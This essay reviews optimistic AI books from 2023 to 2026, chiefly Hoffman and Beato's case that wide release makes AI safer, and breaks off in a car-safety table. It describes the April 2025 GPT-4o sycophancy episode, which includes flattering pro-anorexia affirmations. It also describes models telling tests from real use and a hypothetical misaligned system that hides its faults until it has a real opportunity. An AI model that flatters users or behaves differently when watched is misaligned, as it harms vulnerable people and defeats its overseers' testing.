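# How optimistic books about AI answer its risks, 2023–2026

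## What are these books, and what fears do they answer?

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several writers have argued in popular books that artificial intelligence (AI) will do people far more good than harm. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the networking site LinkedIn, has written two of these books. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has also written two, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the educator Salman Khan have written one each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom belongs with them, although he describes a good outcome without forecasting it. Their readers had recently heard a great deal about AI's dangers. In the spring of 2023, many of the people who build AI signed a statement that listed it alongside nuclear war as a threat to human survival, while other researchers objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was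 already doing.

### Language models and some terms

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a computer program that can write, summarise and translate after training on a great quantity of text. Its answers come from a neural network rather than from rules written by its developers. The network consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. In the first stage of training, the program predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely next time. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights hold patterns of grammar, fact and style. In a later stage, people rate the model's answers, and the developers use the ratings to adjust the weights again so that the program behaves like an assistant.

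According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, building a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers still poorly understand how their systems work internally. Tests before release help, but they do not reliably predict how a system will perform in real use. An optimist can take this as a reason to release systems early and learn from what happens, while a pessimist can take it as a reason to build nothing much stronger until somebody can predict what it will do.

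Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Definitions vary, and the threshold moves. In *Co-Existence*, Mollick (2026) describes the present as a time before "true AGI", although AI systems have already reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its makers and users did not intend. It ranges from a chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking to a powerful system that resists correction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

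The gravest fear in the debate is that a misaligned superintelligence would permanently escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to do this, but found that they were getting better at working on their own. It also found that they could more often tell a test from real use, which makes a dangerous ability easier to miss.

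### The warnings of 2023

Two short documents set the terms on which the optimists had to argue. One is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

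The letter's signatories expressed their fears as questions. Should people let machines flood the channels of information with propaganda? Should they automate even the fulfilling jobs, or build minds that might one day outnumber and replace them? The signatories held that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide such matters. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed early on, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The total later passed 31,000, but no major lab paused.

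The letter was less hostile to AI than readers may remember. Its signatories wanted to be confident that AI was safe before it became more powerful. They did not ask for a halt to all AI research, and they looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. Most of the optimistic authors also want safety, so much of the disagreement is over whether it must come first.

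The other document is a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

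The sentence deliberately gives no probability, no account of how extinction would come about and no policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and hoped that such a brief statement would open the discussion. Its brevity also let people who agreed on very little else sign it together. The statement therefore shows that many experts took the danger seriously, but not how large they thought it was. It also made it harder to argue that only people ignorant of the technology were afraid of it.

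The campaigners' demands have since grown. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

### The objection from ethics

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell had co-written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Three days after the letter was published, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accused its signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that the focus on imagined digital minds drew attention away from harms companies were already causing: exploited workers, stolen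 data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces existing oppression, and a growing concentration of power. They called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' output. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

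These concerns do not depend on AGI ever arriving. A model trained on human writing also learns the racist and sexist patterns in it, and an employer who uses the model to sort job applications may repeat them at scale. Developers also train models on personal material that people never offered for that purpose. In a January 2025 talk covered by Knowledge at Wharton, Hoffman himself named privacy among the problems that worry the executives he works with. The early evidence on jobs is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

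### The books

Hoffman published first. On 15 March 2023, a week before the date on the pause letter, he announced *Impromptu*, written with GPT-4 as a kind of co-author. Marginal Revolution's *First book written with GPT-4* (2023) reproduced his post, in which he said the book was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind. Two years later, he and the journalist Greg Beato made a fuller argument in *Superagency*, which addresses people who are only now catching on to AI's effects.

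Khan and Mollick write for readers with a practical problem. *Brave New Words* (Khan, 2024) offers a plan for using AI in schools. The LSE Review of Books (2024) describes its central promise as a personal tutor that is available day and night, adapts its teaching to the student, and asks questions without being prompted. *Co-Intelligence* (Mollick, 2024) offers similar guidance for both offices and classrooms.

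Other books make larger forecasts. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives dates for when people and machines will merge. Socher (2026), in *The Eureka Machine*, predicts a superintelligence that improves itself until it reaches theoretical limits, and he runs a company that is trying to build one. Diamandis and Kotler, in *We Are as Gods*, say that people must train their minds to keep up with the tools they have made. According to Kirkus Reviews, Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, compares the present to the end of the Middle Ages in *The Next Renaissance*. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is different, because it is a work of philosophy about a world whose practical problems are over.

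| Book | Author | Date | Intended reader | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Impromptu* | Hoffman, with GPT-4 | March 2023 | Anyone curious about what GPT-4 can do | AI is a partner that amplifies human ability in education, business and creative work |
| *Deep Utopia* | Bostrom | 2024 | Readers with a taste for philosophy | If superintelligence arrives safely and people use it well, the remaining problem is what to live for |
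| *Co-Intelligence* | Mollick | April 2024 | Workers, managers and teachers | People should learn to work with AI as co-worker, co-teacher and coach, without letting it mislead them |
| *Brave New Words* | Khan | May 2024 | Teachers, parents and students | AI can support teachers and give every student a personal tutor |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Kurzweil | June 2024 | General readers | AI will pass human intelligence within the decade, and by 2045 people will connect their brains to it |
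| *Superagency* | Hoffman and Beato | January 2025 | People new to AI, excited or anxious | When millions get hands-on access to AI at once, each gains from the others' use of it as well as from their own |
| *The Next Renaissance* | Kass | January 2026 | General readers | AI marks a turning point comparable to the first Renaissance, with risks attached |
| *We Are as Gods* | Diamandis and Kotler | April 2026 | Readers of self-help and popular science | Technology is bringing abundance, and people must adapt their minds to live well with it |
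| *The Eureka Machine* | Socher | September 2026 | Funders, founders, researchers and sceptics | AI will bring a century's worth of scientific breakthroughs in ten years |
| *Co-Existence* | Mollick | October 2026 | Workers, managers and parents | People must learn to live with AI that is sometimes, but not always, better than they are |

### Three positions, often taken for two

Some people think AI is powerful, or soon will be, and that it will go well. Others agree that it is powerful but think it will go badly. A third group thinks AI is overhyped, that companies exaggerate what their products can do, and that talk of both paradise and apocalypse is a sales pitch. Public argument tends to sort people into those for AI and those against it, which hides differences that matter for judging the books.

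Kurzweil and the pessimists both expect machines that far surpass people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) think such machines would develop goals of their own and easily win any conflict. Gebru and her co-authors reject the expectation itself. A sceptic who calls superintelligence a fantasy may therefore stop a reader worrying about it, but gives the reader no reason to believe Kurzweil, whose good future depends on it. The same confusion affects the books' critics, since a hostile reviewer may think the author too calm about a very powerful technology or too credulous about a modest one.

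Evidence of progress affects the three positions differently. When Mollick wrote *Co-Intelligence*, chatbots failed at basic arithmetic, and the Olympiad results came soon after. This weakens the view that AI's abilities were mostly show, but a narrower complaint about reliability still holds, since Mollick still lists counting the objects in a picture among the things AI does badly. Rapid progress does not help decide between the optimist and the pessimist, because both predicted it. It also does not refute the ethics critics' case about labour and power, which may well get stronger as the systems become more capable.

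The books in the table start from the view, held with varying confidence, that AI is powerful and can go well. The British publisher's page for *Co-Intelligence* sets Mollick apart from "AI evangelists and AI doom-mongers". Kirkus Reviews calls Kass "guardedly optimistic". Diamandis and Kotler present *We Are as Gods* as part warning, but their optimism still has an obvious gap. The Kirkus review says the book lacks any discussion of who will control the technologies.

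Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with what might happen if AI development went wrong, and did much to start the present worry about AI. In *Deep Utopia*, he supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, and asks what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" condition, where human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. He assumes this outcome and does not predict it, so *Deep Utopia* is not evidence that AI will turn out well.

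### Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

In the introduction to *What Could Possibly Go Right*, Hoffman and Beato list the fears they are answering: extinction by superintelligent machines, catastrophe caused by people who misuse AI, mass unemployment, human obsolescence, and a small elite that keeps whatever benefits there are. They acknowledge that some AI developers share the fear of extinction.

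*Superagency* sorts the people in the debate under four nicknames, which are now used well beyond the book. In its account, doomers believe misaligned superintelligences might, in the worst case, destroy humanity. Gloomers think the doomers distract everyone from nearer risks such as lost jobs, disinformation and bias. Zoomers expect the gains to exceed the risks by so much that developers should press ahead. Bloomers are also hopeful but want people to develop AI carefully, and they think the quickest way to make it safe and useful is to let many different people use it. Hoffman calls himself a bloomer.

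These are Reid Hoffman's names for his opponents and himself, and they favour his side. In an interview with Quartz, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, he placed bloomers between two extremes, which makes his own view look moderate before anyone has examined it. Kirkus Reviews saw less of a middle course in *Superagency* and called its ideas "industry-friendly". His categories also shift. In the Quartz interview, the doomers included people who fear that job losses will destroy society, but when he spoke at Wharton, Knowledge at Wharton reported, the gloomers were the ones who saw unemployment as inevitable.

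That last description doesn't fit the ethics critics well. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the race to build ever larger systems is the result of decisions made for profit, not "a preordained path," and that the law could change those decisions. Hoffman's scheme also has no name for people who think AI is less capable than its makers claim.

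## Does giving everyone access to AI make it safer?

In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato argue that developers make AI safer by releasing it early to as many people as possible. This may seem counterintuitive, because more users will have more accidents. They begin with people's fears about AI, then discuss what people gain by using it and how developers learn from users' complaints.

### From lost agency to safer machines

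Hoffman thinks most fears about AI are concerns about agency, a person's ability to make choices and act on them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a public conversation, he included worries about personal data, misinformation and jobs. He said the same of killer robots when he spoke to Goldman (2025) in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*. He told her that new technology usually takes away some choices and gives people larger ones, as the car did when it replaced the horse.

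The argument that access to AI gives people more control over their lives works well for jobs and privacy. Someone who loses a job to AI loses some of that control, but might regain it if the same AI helps them find or learn other work. The argument works badly for extinction, because new choices can't compensate people who are dead.

In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato respond to people's fear of losing control by proposing to give them more of it. They want billions of people to have "equitable, hands-on access" to AI and to experiment with it in ways they choose themselves. By "superagency" they mean that each person gains both from using AI and from what others do with it. A modest example comes from one reader of the book, who uses AI to make his blog clearer, which benefits his readers even if they don't use AI themselves. Hoffman's favourite example is a medical assistant on every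 phone, for the many people who cannot reach a doctor late on a Friday night.

Wide access can make AI safer because, when millions of people use a product, they run into its faults and the developers hear about them. Hoffman explained in an interview, *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), that developers watch whether and how people use a product, and read what users and journalists say about it. Competition gives developers a reason to listen, because customers who dislike OpenAI's product can switch to Anthropic's. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing AI to the public in steps and correcting faults as people find them.

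The interviewer was not sure that access to AI gave anyone much of a say, because if one person gives up ChatGPT in protest, hundreds of millions of others keep using it. Hoffman answered that one person's objection may have no effect, but a company is likely to act when many people make the same one.

It follows, on this view, that innovation and safety support each other. Developers who find faults fix them, and the fixes let them build more powerful systems, much as better brakes allowed faster cars. Regulation that slows innovation would therefore slow the fixes too.

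The point about feedback is the weakest, because people can only complain about what they notice. When the same interviewer asked about harms that users cannot see, Hoffman replied that some people expect AI to make us give up deciding things for ourselves, but that those who try ChatGPT don't find this happening to them. He offered this as a "quasi-argument" against the worry. It is a weak one, because somebody who has slowly come to rely on a chatbot's judgement may not notice the change, and may well rate the product highly.

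### A compass instead of a blueprint

Hoffman and Beato's guiding rule, which they call a "techno-humanist compass", is to choose the paths on which technology broadly increases what people can do, alone and together. They prefer a compass to a blueprint because nobody knows where AI is going, and a traveller with a compass can change course. They also use the image to answer the charge of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic regardless of what people want. They think people will build whatever can be built, but that people can influence its form if they get involved early.

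A compass gives a direction but no rule for when to stop. Suppose one company releases a powerful model today and another holds a similar one back for six months of tests. The first can say it is following the compass because it gives people new abilities sooner, and the second can say so because it protects the abilities they already have.

Hoffman and his co-author argue mainly against the precautionary principle, the rule that a technology should be held back until it is shown to be safe enough. They object that regulators who write rules in advance must imagine what will go wrong. Hoffman said at the Council on Foreign Relations that this assumes too much of anyone's intelligence, including his own. They also argue that strict precaution blocks improvements that would have made the technology safer. As part of their case against delay, they add that a ban restrains only those who obey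 it.

The opposite rule is permissionless innovation, under which companies may release new products without prior approval and society deals with harms afterwards. Thierer, its best-known advocate, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that if precaution wins, people will get fewer and worse services at higher prices. Hoffman and Beato lean this way, but Hoffman accepts more regulation than the label suggests. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI, under which leading labs drew up security plans and attacked their own systems to find weaknesses. He also wants regulators to define a harm, measure it and charge companies more as it grows. In his example, a social media platform might pay almost nothing if one person saw a terrorist video, a fee once 10,000 people had seen it, and a larger fee at 100,000. The company would work out how to avoid the fees.

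This is a sensible way to treat harms that are small and frequent. It doesn't work for harms like engineered pandemics, where setting a fee would make no sense because the first occurrence would be a disaster.

Hoffman seems to see this, because he makes an exception for models whose weights the developer publishes. Anyone can copy and retrain such a model, and the developer cannot recall it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that somebody could alter one to give advice on making anthrax, and that developers should be careful about what they publish. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model that month, he complained to Goldman that there was no testing data on how easily criminals or terrorists could retrain it. He therefore applies the precautionary principle to a narrow class of products, because he wants evidence before a release that nobody can reverse.

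### A fault that occurs once in a million uses

The best part of the case for wide release is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a chatbot has a fault that appears, on average, once in a million uses, and that each use is independent of the others. If *p* is the chance of the fault in one use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million, the results are:

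| Uses | Average number of times the fault appears | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | About 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | About 95% |
| 100 million | 100 | Practically certain |

A company that runs 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss this fault. By the time the public has used the product 100 million times, the fault will have appeared about 100 times. No test team could type that many questions. Skilled testers do better than the table implies because they deliberately look for faults instead of picking questions at random, but they can't think of all the odd things people ask.

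Releasing an AI system in stages improves the trade-off between finding faults and exposing people to them. If a company gives access to a few thousand people, then a million, then everyone, it may catch the common faults while there are few users, and leave only the rare ones for the full release. This is clearly a good approach for a chatbot that sometimes gets a recipe wrong.

If the fault does something nobody can undo, such as helping a user release a deadly virus, the same table applies, but the last column becomes the chance of a catastrophe. That chance is about 1% during testing before release, which can be done somewhere secure. After 100 million uses, a catastrophe is practically certain. Wide access reveals the fault by letting it happen, and there may be no chance to release a corrected version afterwards.

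Many harms fall between the recipe and the virus. People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?*, a critical review of *Superagency*, cites Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, and suggests that the stakes may be too high for trial and error. OpenAI can change ChatGPT after a death like his, but it can't undo the death. A harm can therefore be reversible for the company and for society as a whole but final for the person harmed.

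Hoffman answered this in a debate with the technologist Aza Raskin, reproduced in the Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*. He said any technology that reaches a million people will hurt some of them, and compared AI to a vaccine that harms five people and saves 5,000. He suspects that chatbots have already prevented more suicides than they have caused. The comparison is fair insofar as it counts the benefits as well as the harm. But regulators make vaccine manufacturers run trials on small groups, then on thousands of volunteers, before a million people get the injection. Vaccines also reach the public in steps, and someone other than the manufacturer decides whether to proceed to the next one.

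A fault may also go unnoticed. In the example, 100 million uses produced 100 occurrences, but a developer learns only from those that somebody recognises and reports. If only one occurrence in a thousand is reported, the chance of getting even one report is below 10%. Such faults could include slightly wrong medical advice, or a bias that shows only when someone compares thousands of answers.

The hardest case is an AI system that hides its own faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models can now more often tell a test from real use. Up to a point this supports Hoffman and Beato, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will reveal its faults once the public uses it. But a misaligned system might behave well in all ordinary use and badly only when it had a real opportunity, such as control of a company's computers. Each use would then no longer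 be an independent trial with the same chance of exposing the fault, and 100 million polite conversations would give the developer almost no evidence of how the system would behave in a situation that had not yet come up.

### The flattering chatbot of April 2025

Three months after *Superagency* appeared, a ChatGPT update tested the theory. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the older model, which took about a day.

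VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports from users that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* described a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

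OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how an update made the company's chatbot more flattering. In the later stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them. The new measure, combined with other changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own, weakened the measure that had kept flattery in check.

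OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the managers relied on the test results and user data instead.

Much of this supports Hoffman and Beato. OpenAI's tests missed the fault, the public found it within days, and the company withdrew the update less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI also learned how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it could hardly have found out in a laboratory. It said this use had been much less common a year earlier. It then published a frank account of its mistakes. The software developer Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the second to a good report on a system failure.

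But user feedback was also part of the cause. In Hoffman's account, people steer AI by showing what they like. Here they showed that they liked flattery, and the training gave them more of it. The small trial was a small-scale version of iterative deployment, and its results supported going ahead. Public complaints eventually worked, and they came from people who saw that something they might enjoy was bad for them. Hoffman counts both kinds of feedback as steering, although they conflicted in this case.

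OpenAI also did not need the public to find the fault, since its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and a few testers had sensed the problem before launch. It still released the update to a service that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using each week. It then promised to test for sycophancy, to let bad behaviour block a launch even when users like the product, and to try some updates on volunteers first. Nearly all of these checks come before release, so iterative deployment partly taught OpenAI to be more cautious.

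The problem was also easy to notice and fix. The flattery was so excessive that people joked about it, and OpenAI could remove it because the model ran on the company's own computers. A model with milder flattery might have stayed in use for months with excellent ratings.

Learning from use also depends on someone collecting and sharing the evidence. Raskin told Hoffman that only the companies could know how many suicides their chatbots had prevented or caused, and that they had good reason not to look because the findings might make them liable. He wanted laws to force them to disclose this information. Hoffman agreed "1000%" and suggested a list of questions that companies would have to answer, to the government first if not to the public. This proposal repairs a weakness in the book's argument, but it relies on regulation.

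### The reviewers' objections

The Kirkus Reviews reviewer criticized *Superagency* for false choices and loose comparisons, singling out a passage that compares regulating language models to outlawing robbery and licensing doctors and lawyers. *Superagency* argues that no regulation of AI can remove all the risk, just as robbery laws do not guarantee that nobody will mug you. The reviewer answered that these are very different fields with different dangers.

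A fair defense of the comparison is that it was meant only to show that rules reduce risk without eliminating it. That point is correct, and it answers anyone who demands perfect safety, but few opponents do. The comparison also supports the opponents' case. Most people are glad to have laws against robbery even though robberies still happen, and licensing is a form of prior approval, since a surgeon has to qualify before the first operation.

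Urban Lehner, a former *Wall Street Journal* correspondent who writes about farming, liked the book much more. In an April 2025 review republished by Asia Times, he called it well informed and said that trying AI had improved his own opinion of it. He expected farmers who remembered the fights over genetically modified crops to enjoy the book's attack on the precautionary principle. But he complained that the book never says how serious the risk of a "Terminator scenario" is, or what should be done about it if it isn't negligible. He doubted that innovation alone could prevent such a danger, even if innovation is a kind of regulation.

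Hoffman has given parts of an answer elsewhere. When Liedtke (2025) asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, Hoffman said he compares risks with that of driving to the airport. He doesn't worry much about a risk of about that size, but he sees a risk to human existence as a reason to put more effort into steering AI. In the debate with Raskin, he put the chance of catastrophe "above zero" and dismissed the 60% figure he attributed to Hinton.

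That leaves a great deal of room, and the airport is a poor comparison. If each of the world's eight billion people separately runs a one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 will die, and everyone else can learn from those deaths and build safer roads. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion die together, the average number of deaths is the same, but nobody would be left to learn anything, and the whole argument of *Superagency* depends on learning.

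Hoffman and Beato have a better reply. They say that AI could help to reduce other great dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. If it does, the relevant comparison is between the total danger with AI and the total danger without it, and a small risk from AI might be worth taking. This is a serious argument, but it requires at least a rough estimate of the size of each risk, so Lehner's question still needs an answer. Hoffman told an interviewer that he wrote the book for two groups: people between sceptical and curious about AI, and people who build the technology. Readers who already fear extinction do not clearly belong to either group.

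In *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, published in Future of Being Human, Andrew Maynard, an Arizona State University professor who studies how societies adopt new technologies, reverses the book's subtitle by asking what could possibly go wrong as people prise "the guardrails of responsibility" off AI. He favours "responsible innovation", which means asking the critical questions before it is too late. The book's reply would be that nobody can think of all the questions beforehand, and the sudden growth in people using ChatGPT for personal advice supports that reply. Sycophancy supports Maynard, because OpenAI had already considered that risk but had not built a test for it.

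The deepest objection comes from Nielsen (2024), *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, a general essay on optimism published about two months before *Superagency*. Nielsen is a scientist who once worked on AI and came to doubt whether he should have. He regards safety as something a society can produce more or less of. Markets supply some kinds of safety, since customers avoid products that hurt them, but they will not supply other kinds and may even resist them. Hoffman, who likes to cite the history of the car, gave an example from it himself when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that manufacturers pushed back against seat belts until the government insisted.

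Nielsen worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, simple and cheap instructions with which a small group could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a superintelligence would probably speed up their discovery, and that there may be no defence against some of them. An AI that faithfully obeys a doomsday cult would be enough to create this danger, even if the system isn't misaligned. User feedback wouldn't protect against it, because the cult would be satisfied with the AI's help.

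Nielsen wants people to keep developing technology and to speed up work on safety, including the kinds that no company can sell, along with work on AI's abilities. Hoffman could agree with most of that, and he already treats terrorism as a special case for regulators. They disagree about how much safety will come as a by-product of making things people want. Hoffman expects a lot, and Nielsen thinks that optimists who rely on this are being foolish.

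### Hoffman in 2026

Hoffman's tone has changed since the first wave of warnings. In December 2023, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’* (Sternlicht, 2023) summarized his view that AI's risks were speed bumps on the way to something transformative. In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato rejected "prohibitions, pauses" and other attempts to control who may build what.

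Hoffman (2026) begins differently in *AI for All Americans*, his essay of 16 September 2026, writing that there is "genuine existential risk" and that it is complicated. He notes that researchers have resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in protest, and says that the people building AI cannot warn the public about their jobs, their children and their lives and then expect to be trusted. He applauds a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow progress on the most powerful models, place independent evaluators inside the labs and coordinate governments' safety requirements. He also welcomes Sam Altman's agreement that pacing and evaluators are needed.

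This is a concession, because evaluators inside a lab can examine a model before the public gets it, and agreeing to a slower pace means accepting that learning from use may not keep up. Hoffman has also become more open to collective decisions. In January 2025 he told Goldman that he had never seen humanity decide together how much disruption to accept, and that the market could broadly make that choice. He now says a town should decide whether it gets a data centre and should bargain in public over the terms.

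He still rejects a moratorium, which he thinks would hand power to less accountable developers in China and elsewhere. Most of the essay is about prosperity. He thinks the plans for pacing AI development leave out how ordinary Americans will benefit, and he wants safety, American leadership and shared wealth to advance together. He spends one paragraph on existential risk and doesn't estimate how large it is, so Lehner's question remains unanswered.

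On 7 December 2026, Reid Hoffman returned to the *Fortune* conference where he had warned against fumbling the future three years earlier. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year* that he predicted a storm of cyberattacks in 2027 and put the chance that people will have to rewrite the internet to withstand AI at "above 0%". He brought up the October attacks that had heated supermarket refrigerators across France. France blames a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it. Hoffman had no inside information, but he guessed that the attackers had used open models stripped of their safety limits. If he is right, the attacks are close to what he warned about in January 2025, and no developer can withdraw those models now.

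Hoffman's remedy is more AI, with the greatest effort going into defence. He also repeated his case against slowing down, less than three months after applauding Amodei's plan to slow down somewhat. He said people hope a pause would let them predict the future, but it wouldn't. He is probably right about prediction, but a pause would also give people time to make repairs. Some repairs are quick, and OpenAI could replace a flattering chatbot in a day. But Hoffman himself pointed out that some of the encryption under threat is built into chips, which take much longer to fix than software. When a repair takes years, finding the fault sooner helps only if attackers take even longer to exploit it.

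## Do past scares about technology show that fears of AI are mistaken?

Hoffman's confidence that people will repair AI's faults in time owes a lot to history. Hoffman and Beato open *Superagency* with inventions that people once dreaded and now take for granted: the printing press, the power loom, the telephone, the camera and the car. Kurzweil fills a long chapter with charts of how much life has improved as technology advanced. None of them sets the argument out formally, but it has four steps:

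1. People feared earlier technologies.
2. The fears proved wrong, or people managed the harm.
3. AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. So fears of AI will probably prove wrong or manageable too.

The conclusion is only that fears of AI are probably mistaken, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. But the argument works only if the past cases are typical and AI resembles them.

### What the worriers got right

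Some past fears about technology were silly, such as critics' worry that the telephone would make friends too transparent to one another. But fifteenth-century critics of the printing press correctly predicted that it would spread heresy and undermine the clergy. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that nearly a century of religious war followed, and that human beings are "very bad at new technologies". He still thinks printing was worth it, as almost everyone does now. People who violently opposed the power loom were also right that it would ruin the hand weavers.

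The automation scare of the early 1960s looks more like a false alarm. *Time* reported in 1961 that labour experts expected machines to keep adding to the "permanently unemployed". Hoffman and Beato point out that American unemployment is now lower than it was then, but by their own account the experts expected this only if business, unions and government did nothing. In 1962 Congress passed a law to retrain workers. It is hard to say how much the law helped, but a warning may look mistaken afterwards because people acted on it.

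In the case of the car, even the argument's first step is doubtful. Hoffman and Beato mention critics who complained that young men were saving up for Model Ts instead of marrying, but the historian Flink (2010), in *Car Culture*, describes a public that wanted cars well before the industry could supply them. Even when critics' fears are foolish, a technology can be dangerous for other reasons. The car's worst harms were ones those critics hardly discussed, including road deaths and carbon dioxide emissions, which McKibben, in *It's Cars That Done It*, blames largely on cars and the distant suburbs they made possible.

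So the second step holds only in a weaker form. People came through all these changes, and few would want to go back, but some of the harm was severe, and much of it fell on people who never benefited.

### Kurzweil's charts

Kurzweil makes the case with fifty graphs showing gradual progress on problems such as poverty, violence and child labour. He says life expectancy has doubled in two centuries, literacy has reached nearly 87% worldwide, and extreme poverty in East Asia fell by 95% between 1990 and 2013. He thinks people overlook this progress because disasters make better television than slow improvements. In a talk covered by AI for Good, a United Nations programme, he said of rising incomes that "people don't feel that way."

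Kurzweil's charts are a good answer to anyone who thinks technology has made life worse on the whole. In The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, Sam Kean doubted most of the book's forecasts but found its record of falling poverty and disease stirring. Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, noted that the spread of democracy had recently reversed. He also complained that Kurzweil dismisses job losses by judging them over a period longer than anyone's lifetime.

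A bigger problem with using the charts to answer fears of catastrophe is that they record what has already happened to large numbers of people, so they cannot show a danger that has not yet come about. A chart of life expectancy drawn in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were close to nuclear war, would have looked encouraging. Kurzweil does not treat the trend as a guarantee. He writes that if people fail to meet the challenges ahead, "our very survival is in question". He gives these challenges a 20-page chapter, compared with 84 pages for the good news.

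### Who made cars safer?

*Superagency* relies most on the car, which Hoffman and Beato use to explain how a dangerous machine became tolerable. They argue that manufacturers in the early, unregulated decades added safety features to win customers. Their example, as Asia Times reported, is the electric starter. Drivers used to start the engine with a hand crank, which could fly back and break a wrist or dislocate a shoulder if the engine backfired. The Saturday Evening Post's *Vintage Ads* (2026) adds that the danger grew as engines became more powerful. Charles Kettering invented the electric starter in 1911, Cadillac offered it the following year, and it eventually became standard without a law requiring it.

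Hoffman used the comparison before the book came out. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 he likened the release of language models to the arrival of commercial cars and said that a society without cars would be worse off.

The other side of the story starts on 9 September 1966, when President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. Ditlow (2016), in *The Car Book 2016*, points out that until that autumn no federal law or agency protected Americans from death on the roads. These figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025):

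| Year | Road deaths in the US | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 2,043 | 40.54 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1959 | 36,223 | 5.17 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1973 | 55,096 | 4.20 |
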